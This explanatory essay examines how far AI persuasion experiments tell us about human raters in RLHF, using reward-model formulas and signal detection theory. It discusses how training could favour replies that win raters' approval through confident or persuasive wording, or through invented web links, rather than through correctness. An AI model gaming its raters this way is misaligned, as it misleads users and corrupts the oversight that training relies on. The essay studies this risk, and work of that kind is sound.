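# Attitude-change experiments and rating tasks in AI training: which findings carry over

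## Attitude experiments, rating tasks and the path from rating to reward

Companies that make AI chatbots start with a language model, a program that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. They then train it to give answers that suit the people who ask, a stage called post-training. Much of post-training relies on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), someone reads two answers from the model and marks the better one. After collecting many thousands of these marks, the company adjusts the model to produce more of what people preferred.

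In a separate body of research on AI persuasion, volunteers talk with a chatbot about immigration or taxes, and researchers measure how far their opinions move. The opinions do move, which raises a worry about RLHF. If an AI can talk people into a political position, perhaps it can also talk its raters into a good rating, whether or not the answer deserves one. How much this research supports that worry depends on how closely the experiments resemble rating tasks.

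An attitude-change experiment measures how much a message or conversation moves people's opinions, compared with a control group. In a rating task, someone scores an AI output or picks the better of two. The people paid to do this are called annotators (many papers call them labelers or crowdworkers). A preference label records an annotator's judgment that one output is better than another. Rating tasks measure approval, a favourable judgment of an output, while attitude-change experiments measure adoption, which means coming to believe what an output says or acting on it.

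### An attitude-change experiment, step by step

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three linked experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. The design is typical apart from its size. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each passed a short writing test, read a consent form that mentioned a possible conversation with an AI, and received one political issue at random. They then rated their agreement with three statements on that issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box.

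The researchers also assigned participants at random to the next stage. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Most of the others chatted with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had instructed to persuade them of a given position. The simplest instruction was "Be as persuasive as you can"; others prescribed a technique, such as telling stories or supplying plenty of facts. Participants had to stay for two turns to earn a fixed fee and could continue for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven turns, or nine minutes. Then they rated the same three statements again.

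The persuasive effect is the average final opinion of the people who talked with the AI minus that of the control group. Subtracting the control group's average accounts for the fact that people's answers can change just because they meet the same question twice or have just written down their reasons. Models given the simplest instruction moved opinion by 8.34 points on the 100-point scale, and models told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

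Participants also answered questions about what they thought of the conversation, but the persuasive effect does not depend on those answers. A participant could find the AI tiresome and still move ten points closer to its position.

### A rating task, step by step

The best-documented rating task is the one OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Later projects have been less open. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

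OpenAI used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, whom it hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked model outputs by quality and wrote replies to delicate requests. They also listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers did the flagging and ranking themselves and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, though this was a soft cutoff. For the written replies, they wanted an average score of 6 out of 7. Contractors were therefore chosen largely because their judgments matched the researchers'. OpenAI then trained them, gave them written instructions and provided a shared chat room for questions.

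In each task, a labeler saw a request and four to nine outputs. Most requests came from OpenAI's customers. Nearly half asked the model to write something, such as a story, and about one in eight was an open question. The labeler scored each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or ignored the instruction. The labeler then ranked the outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed when two seemed about equally good. A clock on the screen showed the time spent.

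The instructions asked for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and set priorities for when these conflicted. Labelers put helpfulness first when they produced the training labels, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when OpenAI evaluated the finished model. When labeling training data, a labeler who ranked a useful but slightly false answer highest may therefore have been following the instructions, so the ranking is not evidence that the answer fooled anyone.

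Labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Ouyang and colleagues consider this high, and it is close to the 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier project on summaries. A second group of labelers, who were hired without the screening test and whose ratings were not used for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. Still, two people with the same instructions chose differently on about a quarter of the pairs.

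It can also be unclear whose opinion a label expresses. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) interprets the role of InstructGPT's labelers as judging new cases the way the researchers would have. Ouyang and colleagues describe their own work in much the same way. But Coyne notes that an instruction to check whether outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves an annotator unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. Participants in attitude-change experiments are asked only what they themselves think. An annotator may be guessing what someone else thinks, and can therefore approve an answer without believing it.

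### From preference labels to reward

A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the roughly 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data gave several hundred thousand preference labels. These labels were used to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people will approve. The reward model was a language model with its last layer replaced so that it produced a single number, the score $r$, for any request and reply.

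The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparison:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises this to 88%. Training starts from poor scores and corrects them. For each pair, it computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the output the annotator chose. If the annotator chose A and the reward model had A one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If the model had A one point behind, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes A's score up and B's down.

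The formula uses only the difference between scores and has no term for whether an answer is true, so a pair of wrong answers still produces a winner. Lambert makes the same point about the data, noting that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives shown and that a model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong.

In the last step the language model practises against the reward model. It receives a request and writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. OpenAI repeated this 256,000 times for InstructGPT, with no person reading the replies along the way. What the model tried to maximise was the score minus a penalty:

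$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the reply, $\pi$ is the probability of that reply under the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is its probability before this step began. The penalty discourages the model from producing replies unlike any the annotators saw, for which the reward model's scores mean little. The penalty is fairly weak. With OpenAI's setting of $\beta = 0.02$, making a reply a thousand times more likely than before lowers the reward by 0.14 points. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of that size shifts an even split to 53 to 47.

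In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, tested how far such scores can be trusted. On ordinary outputs, their reward model for helpfulness predicted people's preferences accurately. For example, when it predicted that people would prefer one reply 80% of the time, they did so about 80% of the time. But as training drove scores much higher, the predictions in places stopped matching people's preferences.

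When a bad argument persuades a participant in an attitude-change experiment, only that participant is affected. A single bad label has even less effect on a reward model, because the other labels outweigh it. But if many annotators share a weakness, such as a tendency to favor confident phrasing, the reward model can learn it and apply it to hundreds of thousands of replies that no annotator will see.

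### Where the reward comes from now

Nobody outside the large AI companies knows how much of today's reward signal (the score that training pushes a model to raise) still comes from human labels. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. But the kinds of reward in use are public, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three, including human feedback.

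One is the automatic check, in which a program compares the model's result with a known solution. This works for many problems in mathematics and programming, where correctness can be established independently of opinion. The other is the rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an output, which is used for open-ended requests where right and wrong are not a simple matter. An AI judge, which is a language model that rates the outputs of AI systems, goes through the criteria one by one, and the training program combines its verdicts into a single number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that a great deal then depends on the quality of the judge.

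Several research projects from 2026 show how little human rating such a set-up may need:

- *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) adds up rubric scores, an overall score and simple checks by code, for instance of length or required keywords. Three ordinary users compared some outputs at the end, purely as a sanity check.
- In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the standard of quality is itself an AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Smaller AI judges learn to reproduce its scores and then supply the reward for training other models.
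- *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) brings people back in by another door. It trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards both when the resulting scores put two replies in the order that human annotators had chosen.

The last of these shows that a simple count can mislead, because a reward from an AI judge today may rest on human preference labels from an earlier stage. Research papers are also not a fair sample of what the big companies do. Lambert reports that professional workforces still produce the preference data for the most popular models, and describes a smaller contract worth about \$500,000, with deliveries over six weeks. Many newcomers, though, skip human data because of the cost and trouble. Companies also now pay people for other work, such as writing prompts or solving tasks at the edge of what models can do. Coyne, writing in the same year, still calls RLHF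 the dominant way of aligning models and describes AI feedback as a major new trend.

Evidence about how people respond to an AI's arguments applies directly only to human labels and to rewards built from them. Rhetoric has no effect on a program that compares two numbers. Only experiments on AI judges can show whether rhetoric affects their judgments.

### How far apart the two kinds of study are

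InstructGPT's labelers read finished outputs written in reply to other people's requests, which is about as far from a political conversation as a rating task gets. Bai and colleagues worked differently. Their crowdworkers held a conversation with the model on any topic or text-based task they liked. At every turn the model offered two replies, the worker picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation gave about four such choices. (In a separate task, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.)

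Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and were paid by the task. Others came from Upwork, where they could be paid by the hour. Anthropic aimed to pay all of them well above California's minimum wage. It chose its regular workers for the quality of their writing and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. When the researchers later labelled a sample of the same pairs, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time.

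| | Attitude-change experiment (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Rating task (Ouyang and colleagues) | Rating task in conversation (Bai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Conversation of 2 to 10 turns; for some, one 200-word message | 4 to 9 finished outputs to score and rank | Own conversation, with two replies to choose from at each turn |
| Topic | Political issues | Mostly customers' requests | Anything the worker brought up |
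| Participants | UK adults who passed a writing test | About 40 contractors, screened for agreement with the researchers | Crowdworkers and freelancers, the regulars picked for their writing |
| Pay | Fixed fee | Contract work; 17 of 19 survey respondents found the pay fair | By task or by hour, above California's minimum wage |
| Instructions | Talk, then report your own opinion | Detailed guide with priorities | Guide with examples, but "helpful" left largely to the worker |
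| Time | 9 minutes on average, usually once | Repeated work, with a clock on the screen | Repeated work; pay by the task favoured quick conversations |
| Outcome measured | Opinion afterwards, against a control group | Ranking of outputs | Choice between two replies |
| Is there a right answer? | Rarely | For some requests | For some requests |
| Was the AI told to persuade? | Yes | No | No |

On several rows the contrast is a matter of degree. Anthropic's workers were in a live exchange on a subject they chose, and in that respect they were more like Hackenburg's participants than InstructGPT's labelers. Some of Hackenburg's participants had no conversation and instead read a short persuasive text written by an AI, much as an annotator reads an output. The format may also affect the labels. Lambert mentions an open question, which he traces to the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether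 the person who writes the prompt should also rate the replies. The concern is that people rating replies to their own prompts have more vanity at stake than people rating replies to a stranger's, and so may reward sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

The bottom row of the table shows the most important difference for this comparison. Hackenburg's models were told to change people's minds. A model in RLHF is not told to do this, but training selects it for approval. Whatever raises the score becomes more common, whether it is a correct answer or an authoritative tone, even if nobody intends it. Selection can also favour honesty, since annotators who catch false claims train the model to avoid them. The 8 or 10 points that a model achieves when told to persuade are therefore a poor estimate of what selection for approval would produce. The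 true figure could be far smaller. It could also be larger for winning ratings specifically, because training makes a very large number of attempts at that.

In one small example, Anthropic told its workers that the model had no internet access and often invented websites, and asked them to check specific claims and never reward a false one. The researchers did not expect much checking, and workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. No one had told the model to deceive anybody, but replies with links looked more helpful, and a reward model trained on such choices may learn to score links highly.

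Hackenburg and colleagues also tried selecting replies with a reward model, which they trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move. At each turn the AI wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. With open-weight Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points compared with the same models without it, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. With the big companies' own models, the persuasion gain was smaller, averaging 0.63 points. Choosing replies by a learned score can thus make an AI more persuasive and slightly less accurate, at least when the score predicts opinion change and the AI is already trying to persuade. In RLHF the score predicts approval, and the experiment does not show how closely approval and opinion change are related.

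## When a finding from one kind of study holds in the other

An experiment has external validity if its result holds beyond the experiment. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, give four reasons why a result might not hold: the people, treatment, outcome or setting may differ from the ones of interest. The treatment is what researchers do to participants, such as having an AI argue with them, and the outcome is what they measure afterwards. No experiment is valid for every purpose, so Egami and Hartman want researchers to name their target first. For RLHF, the target is the effect of persuasive wording on annotators' ratings.

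In symbols, an experiment estimates an average difference:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\,Y(T=1,\,c) - Y(T=0,\,c)\,\right]$$

Here $P$ is the group of participants, $T$ is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it, $Y$ is the outcome and $c$ is the setting. The target has the same form, but $P$ is the group of annotators, $T$ is a difference in wording, $Y$ is a rating and $c$ is a paid labeling job. The result carries over in full only if these four changes leave the average unchanged.

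### What differs, and what researchers can adjust for

A difference in participants doesn't affect whether a finding carries over if the traits that decide who takes part are unrelated to how strongly people respond. If they are related, researchers can still correct for the traits they measured. Egami and Hartman did this for a Miami experiment in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people. They adjusted for age, sex, race, ideology, religiosity and party to match Florida's adult population. The estimated effect stayed about the same but became less certain. A similar correction could make volunteers resemble annotators in age or education, but it couldn't account for a screening test that no volunteer took.

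For a finding to carry over, the version of the treatment in the experiment must have the same average effect as the version of interest. In attitude-change experiments, the treatment group usually receives a message written to persuade, and the control group receives none. In rating tasks, annotators see two or more answers to the same request, and the wording matters only to the extent that it differs between the answers.

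The outcome raises a similar problem. A finding carries over only if the treatment affects the measured outcome as much as it would affect the outcome of interest. Ratings measure whether people approve of a message, while attitude-change experiments measure whether they adopt its position, and people can do either without the other.

Settings differ in instructions, pay, time limits and repetition. Egami and Hartman require that a setting change the effect only through features that researchers have measured. Such features are hard to adjust for when they do not vary within the experiment. For example, researchers could estimate the effect of a time limit if half the volunteers in a persuasion study had one, but if none did, any claim about hurried annotators would rest on outside knowledge.

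Statistical methods can adjust for new people and new settings, provided these conditions hold. For treatments and outcomes, Egami and Hartman find no general method that avoids very strong assumptions, and they advise researchers to design the experiment closer to the target. Attitude-change experiments and rating tasks differ most in their treatments and outcomes, so reweighting the participants cannot convert the 8.34 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured into a number of bad labels.

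### Why the direction can hold when the size does not

Egami and Hartman distinguish the goal of carrying over an effect's size from that of carrying over only its direction, which requires much weaker assumptions.

Suppose that annotators read quickly and that persuasive wording moves them a quarter as much as it moves volunteers in an experiment. The experimental result is then four times too large for annotators, but its direction is right. The direction stays right however much the effect shrinks, as long as some of it remains, so someone who cares only about direction does not need to know the factor. The direction changes only if an opposing effect outweighs the original one. This could happen in rating tasks, where an annotator told never to reward a false claim may grow suspicious of a confident answer full of statistics and mark it down for the features that would persuade a casual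 reader.

Egami and Hartman recommend guarding against such reversals by deliberately varying the people, treatments, outcomes or settings in a study. The variations should be wide enough that the effect in the target lies between the smallest and largest effects in the study. If all the effects in the study are positive, the effect in the target must then be positive too. Their example is a set of four survey experiments in the United States and Denmark on how party supporters assign credit and blame for economic news. Germany resembles Denmark in some respects and the United States in others, so a pattern found in both plausibly holds in Germany too. When most but not all variations show the effect, they propose a statistical test to count the variations with good enough evidence for it.

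By this standard, a hundred persuasion studies that all use opinion scales and do not pay participants for their attention would be weak evidence about trained annotators, because annotators work under conditions outside the range studied. A few studies that also include ratings, instructions and rewards for accuracy would be stronger evidence.

### From persuasion to rating errors

If persuasive wording does raise approval, signal detection theory provides a way to calculate how many wrong answers raters approve as a result. Psychologists first used the theory to study how people detect faint sounds and lights. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses in lie detection, jury decisions, medical diagnosis and factory inspection.

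Consider a judge who accepts or rejects checkable answers, meaning answers that someone can show to be right or wrong without relying on opinion. The theory represents how convincing each answer seems to the judge as a single number. Right answers seem more convincing on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong answers seem more convincing than some right ones. The judge accepts every answer whose number reaches a threshold, called the criterion. Discriminability ($d'$, or "d-prime") measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. It is the difference between the average number for right answers and the average for wrong ones, in standard deviations.

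Researchers cannot observe the impressions, but they can work backwards from two percentages. Let $H$ be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and let $F$ be the false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so $z(0.50) = 0$ and $z(0.77)$ is about 0.75. The second formula gives the position of the criterion, $c$. When $c$ is zero, the criterion is neutral, halfway between the two averages. A negative $c$ means the judge leans towards accepting.

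Take a judge with $d' = 1.5$ and a neutral criterion. Put the average wrong answer at 0 and the average right answer at 1.5, which places the criterion at 0.75. The judge accepts 77% of right answers and 23% of wrong ones. Now suppose that persuasive wording lowers the criterion by 0.4, to 0.35. (The size is not arbitrary: Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured an average shift of about this much in 14 AI judges.)

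| | Neutral criterion | Criterion lowered by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 77% | 87% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 23% | 36% |
| Accuracy if half the answers are right | 77% | 76% |
| Accuracy if one in five is right | 77% | 68% |
| Accuracy if four in five are right | 77% | 83% |

The false approval rate rises by more than half, but when half the answers are right and half are wrong, accuracy falls by only about one percentage point. The judge makes more mistakes on wrong answers and fewer on right ones, so these changes nearly cancel out. If most answers are right, accuracy improves. A company that checks only its annotators' overall accuracy could therefore miss a large change in how many wrong answers they approve.

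Accuracy can also differ between people whose memories are about equally good. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two people in a memory test who must say which faces they have seen before. One correctly identifies 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to have seen half of the new ones, for an overall score of 74%. Both have a $d'$ of about 2, and the second person scores lower only because they say yes more readily.

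The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in criterion, which remedies for failing eyesight or attention would not fix. Similarly, an annotator who approves too many wrong answers may be unable to spot the errors, or may spot them and still be too willing to approve.

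### What sets the criterion

Persuasion is only one of the things that can move a criterion. According to Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, a judge who wants the best result on average should consider how common right answers are and what each kind of mistake costs. Measured from the average wrong answer, the best criterion is

$$\frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\left[\ln\frac{\text{share of wrong answers}}{\text{share of right answers}} + \ln\frac{\text{cost of accepting a wrong answer}}{\text{cost of rejecting a right one}}\right]$$

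If half the answers are right and both mistakes are equally bad, the logarithms are zero and the best criterion is the neutral one. If four in five answers are right, the best criterion drops to about −0.17, and the ideal judge approves 57% of wrong answers. The judge does this without any persuasion, because accepting doubtful answers leads to fewer mistakes when most answers are right. If accepting a wrong answer is also four times as bad as rejecting a right one, the two logarithms cancel and the criterion returns to neutral. Landy reports that people typically move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough.

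Researchers therefore need to compare a high false approval rate with the rate for the same answers in plainer wording before concluding that persuasion took place.

Even then, a lower criterion can mean either that the judge is demanding less of each answer or that every answer seems better than before. Witt, Taylor and colleagues demonstrated this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which tails at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter. They simulated observers sorting lines into long and short. The tails changed how long the lines looked but not the observers' threshold for "long". The measured criterion still shifted, while $d'$ stayed the same.

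In a rating task, one annotator may come to believe a wrong answer, while another doubts it but approves it because it is well written. The first is adoption and the second is approval alone, and both may produce the same percentages. The difference does not affect the reward model, which learns from the label either way. But a criterion shift in rating data does not show that annotators changed their minds, and an attitude-change experiment does not capture every way of winning approval.

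Persuasive wording reduces accuracy far more when it favours wrong answers than when it lifts right and wrong answers equally, as assumed so far. If it lifts only wrong answers by 0.4, discriminability falls from 1.5 to 1.1. A judge who keeps the criterion at 0.75 still accepts 77% of right answers but now accepts 36% of wrong ones, and accuracy on an even mix drops to 71%.

### Choosing between two answers

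A preference label usually comes from comparing two answers, which a judge can do without a criterion. In the simplest model, the judge forms an impression of each answer and picks the one that seems more convincing.

Suppose one answer is right and the other wrong. On average the right answer leads by $d'$, less whatever extra persuasiveness the wrong answer has, which we can write as $b$. Each impression varies with a standard deviation of 1. If the two vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The chance of choosing the wrong answer is then

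$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{b - d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point. For the judge with $d' = 1.5$, the chance is 14% when the answers are equally persuasive ($b = 0$) and 22% when the wrong answer has an advantage of $b = 0.4$. The judge picks the wrong answer more often than the right one only if $b$ is larger than $d'$.

Persuasiveness that both answers share cancels out of the formula. If a confident tone makes both seem 0.4 more convincing, the chance of error stays at 14%. But if the judge accepted or rejected answers one at a time, the same tone would raise the false approval rate from 23% to 36%. Comparing answers therefore gives some protection that a yes-or-no verdict, such as a rubric item, does not.

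This cancelling is a strong reason not to apply the headline numbers of attitude-change experiments to preference labels. Those numbers compare a persuasive message with no message. Part of the effect may come from qualities that nearly all of a model's outputs share, such as fluency and patience, and these would cancel between two outputs of the same model. The difference between two kinds of message is closer to what $b$ stands for. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion 2.26 points further than models given the simplest instruction, which is much less than either effect on its own.

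When both answers are wrong, the formula gives the more persuasive one a probability of $\Phi(b/\sqrt{2})$ of winning, which is 61% when $b = 0.4$. A Bradley–Terry reward model that learned from many such pairs would score the persuasive answer about 0.45 points higher. In InstructGPT's training, the penalty for making a reply a thousand times more likely was only 0.14 points. So even though cancelling protects a single comparison, repeated selection can still make all of a model's replies more persuasive.

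### The assumptions behind the numbers

The percentages depend on three assumptions, including that impressions follow a normal curve and that right and wrong answers vary equally in how convincing they seem. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal variation especially doubtful. Wrong answers might well vary more, since some are absurd and others are wrong in a single detail. If they do, the calculated $d'$ changes even when only the criterion has moved. Lowering the criterion raises $z(H)$ by more than $z(F)$, so a judge who has only become more lenient can seem to have become better at the task.

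Researchers can test for equal variance with a rating scale, but not with a yes-or-no task. On a scale from 1 to 7, like the one InstructGPT's labelers used, they can count scores of 2 and above as acceptance, then scores of 3 and above, and so on, which gives six criteria from one set of ratings. They then plot $z(H)$ against $z(F)$ for each criterion, and if the variances are equal, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1. The test requires knowing which answers were right, and many requests that annotators see, such as a request for a story, have no right answer.

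Whether an annotator's errors on two answers are independent matters most when the annotator compares them. An annotator who misunderstands the request may misjudge both answers in the same way, and this shared error cancels in the comparison, just as shared persuasiveness does. If the two impressions have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of choosing the wrong answer at $b = 0$ falls from 14% to 7%.

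Averaging the impressions of several independent annotators reduces noise but not the bias they share, so it helps only when there is a right answer. Suppose five annotators all feel the same pull of $b = 0.4$, and the label follows their average impression. When one answer is right, the chance of a wrong choice falls from 22% with one annotator to 4% with five. When both answers are wrong, the chance of choosing the more persuasive one rises from 61% to 74%.

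Real comparisons also depart from the simple model. In *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008) re-analysed seventeen perception experiments in which people chose between two stimuli shown in sequence, and ran one of their own. They found little evidence that such choices are free of bias, and their own data contradicted the $\sqrt{2}$ relation. People often favour the first or the second stimulus regardless of what it contains. If annotators do the same with answers, randomising the order keeps this bias from favouring either kind of answer, though it still adds errors. The 14% and 22% are therefore better used to understand how the quantities relate than to predict results for a particular group of annotators.

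### Why opinion points do not convert into a criterion shift

A measured persuasive effect can't be put directly into these formulas, because criterion shifts are in standard deviations of a judge's impressions and effects on opinion are in points on a scale. Wixted describes a balance whose readings of a 20-gram mass vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 grams. A shift of 0.4 grams is two standard deviations on that balance. On a cruder balance with a standard deviation of 2 grams, the same shift is a fifth of a standard deviation and would be hard to notice.

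To convert Hackenburg's 8.34 points into standard deviations, we would need to know the corresponding noise, which is how much one annotator's impressions vary between equally good answers. If the noise were 25 points, the shift would be 0.33 standard deviations, and the judge in the worked example would accept 34% of wrong answers. If it were 10 points, the shift would be 0.83 standard deviations, and the judge would accept 53%. The spread of participants' opinions on immigration can't be used instead, because it comes from differences in their values and experiences.

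The right standard deviation would not be enough either, because the two scales measure different things. The points measure agreement with a political statement, while the criterion is how convincing an answer must seem before a judge accepts it. Most political statements also have no established right answer, so $H$ and $F$ can't be calculated for them. To measure a criterion shift, researchers have to show judges both right and wrong answers, each with and without the persuasive wording, and record which ones the judges accept.

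## Theory and tests of shallow judgment under time pressure

How well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones depends partly on how much thought the judge gives them. Two theories of persuasion from the 1980s hold that hurried or indifferent people judge a message by different features than careful people do. This difference would matter for annotators who work under time pressure.

### Two theories of careful and careless judgment

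In the elaboration likelihood model, a theory by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, elaboration means thinking about the merits of what a message claims. People do a lot of it when they have both the motivation and the ability. Motivation is high when the issue affects them or they must answer for their judgment. Ability depends on having time, some knowledge of the subject and no distractions. When people have both, their opinions depend mostly on how good the arguments seem. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route.

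When people lack the motivation or ability to think a message through, they rely more on cues, which are features that make a message seem right without bearing on whether it is. Length, fluent wording, a confident tone and signs of expertise can all be cues. Judging by cues is called the peripheral route, and judging by careful thought is the central route. The two routes are ends of a scale, and most judgments fall somewhere between them.

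Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction. In systematic processing, people weigh the content of a message, while in heuristic processing they apply rules of thumb, such as "experts are usually right" or "a long answer must have a lot behind it". The model adds that people keep thinking until they are as confident in their judgment as they want to be. A rule of thumb often makes them confident enough at once. If the stakes rise, they want more confidence and start to examine the content, provided they are able to.

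In this model, a rule of thumb can also influence careful reading when the content is hard to assess. Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing*, gave students a description of a new telephone answering machine from either the magazine *Consumer Reports* or a retailer's sales pamphlet. Students who thought their opinion mattered little mostly followed the source. Those who thought it mattered followed the arguments when these were clearly strong or clearly weak. But when the arguments were ambiguous, the source still affected these students' judgment, because those who trusted it had more favourable thoughts about the same text.

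### The examination experiment

The best-known test of the elaboration likelihood model is *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981). The researchers played 145 University of Missouri students a recorded proposal that all final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive examination in their main subject, which few students would welcome. The researchers told them that the university wanted the recordings rated for broadcast quality, so the students did not know that the study was about their opinions.

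The researchers randomly varied three things. Some students heard that the examination might begin the following year, which would affect them, and others that it might begin in ten years, which would not. Some heard strong arguments based on statistics and other data, such as evidence that standardised test scores had improved at universities with such an examination. Others heard weak arguments based on opinion and anecdote, such as one about the author's friend, who had taken the examination and now had a prestigious job. Finally, the researchers attributed the proposal either to a national commission on higher education led by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school.

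Afterwards the students rated the idea of the examination and how much they agreed with it. Strong arguments were much more persuasive than weak ones among students the examination could affect, and the source made little difference. For the other students, the source mattered more than the quality of the arguments. The experiment varied three factors with two levels each, which left only about 18 students in each of the eight groups, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

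The students in the ten-year condition resemble annotators in that they rated a proposal that would never affect them. An annotator who judges a reply to a stranger's tax question has no personal stake in the advice either, although pay and supervision may provide another reason to take care.

### Distraction and hurry

Distraction affects people's ability to think about a message, but not their motivation to do so. Petty, Wells and Brock (1976), in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, had students listen to a message about tuition fees while noting where an X flashed on a screen. The more often the X appeared, the less students could think about the message. Distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong arguments less so. The researchers proposed that distraction interrupts whatever thoughts a message would otherwise provoke. Students would then think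 of fewer objections to weak arguments, which increases agreement, and have fewer favorable thoughts about strong ones, which reduces it.

Time pressure had a similar effect in a task much closer to annotation. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Lay-Inferences*, asked trainee teachers in Israel to grade a pupil's essay. Everyone read the same essay, but the pupil's name suggested one of two ethnic backgrounds. The name influenced the grade more when the trainees were short of time, and less when they expected to have to justify their grades.

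Hurried people respond less to the content, so they also undervalue good answers, and neither result means that they are easier to persuade in general. When they compare a correct but plain answer with a wrong but polished one, both changes would favour the wrong answer.

### The replication record

Carpenter (2015) pooled decades of these experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the ELM's Argument Quality × Processing Type Predictions*. As the theory predicts, argument quality made more difference when researchers had set up conditions for people to think carefully. However, small experiments with disappointing results often go unpublished, so the meta-analysis may overstate this effect.

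*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) repeated ten published findings with 2,696 students from 20 university participant pools and 737 people online. One, from Cacioppo, Petty and Morris (1983), was that argument quality mattered more to people who enjoy thinking (those with a high "need for cognition"). Strong arguments again persuaded better than weak ones, but need for cognition made no detectable difference to the size of that effect.

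Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) argued in *Replicating and Fixing Failed Replications* that the *Many Labs 3* replication had departed from the original in ways that would hide the effect, such as using a shorter message and a shorter questionnaire for the personality trait. When they ran both versions, the original finding reappeared in the one they considered sound but not in the *Many Labs 3* version.

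Ebersole and colleagues tested that reply with 1,219 people at nine sites. They found the effect with the improved version, but it accounted for only about half a percent of the variation in opinions. They could not confirm that the improved version worked better than their own. The evidence therefore gives some support for the predicted direction and very little for a large effect.

All these replications concern a personality trait, which is a weak way to vary how much people think. None tested distraction or time limits, which can prevent thought altogether. The replications, both failed and successful, are therefore not evidence for or against the claim that hurry makes annotators' judgment shallower. They do give a reason to doubt that a company could prevent shallow judgment by hiring people who enjoy thinking.

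### How much time annotators have

Contracts for commercial data work often specify how long tasks should take. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the AI company and its supplier of workers agree on an "average handling time" for each type of task, which determines the deadlines.

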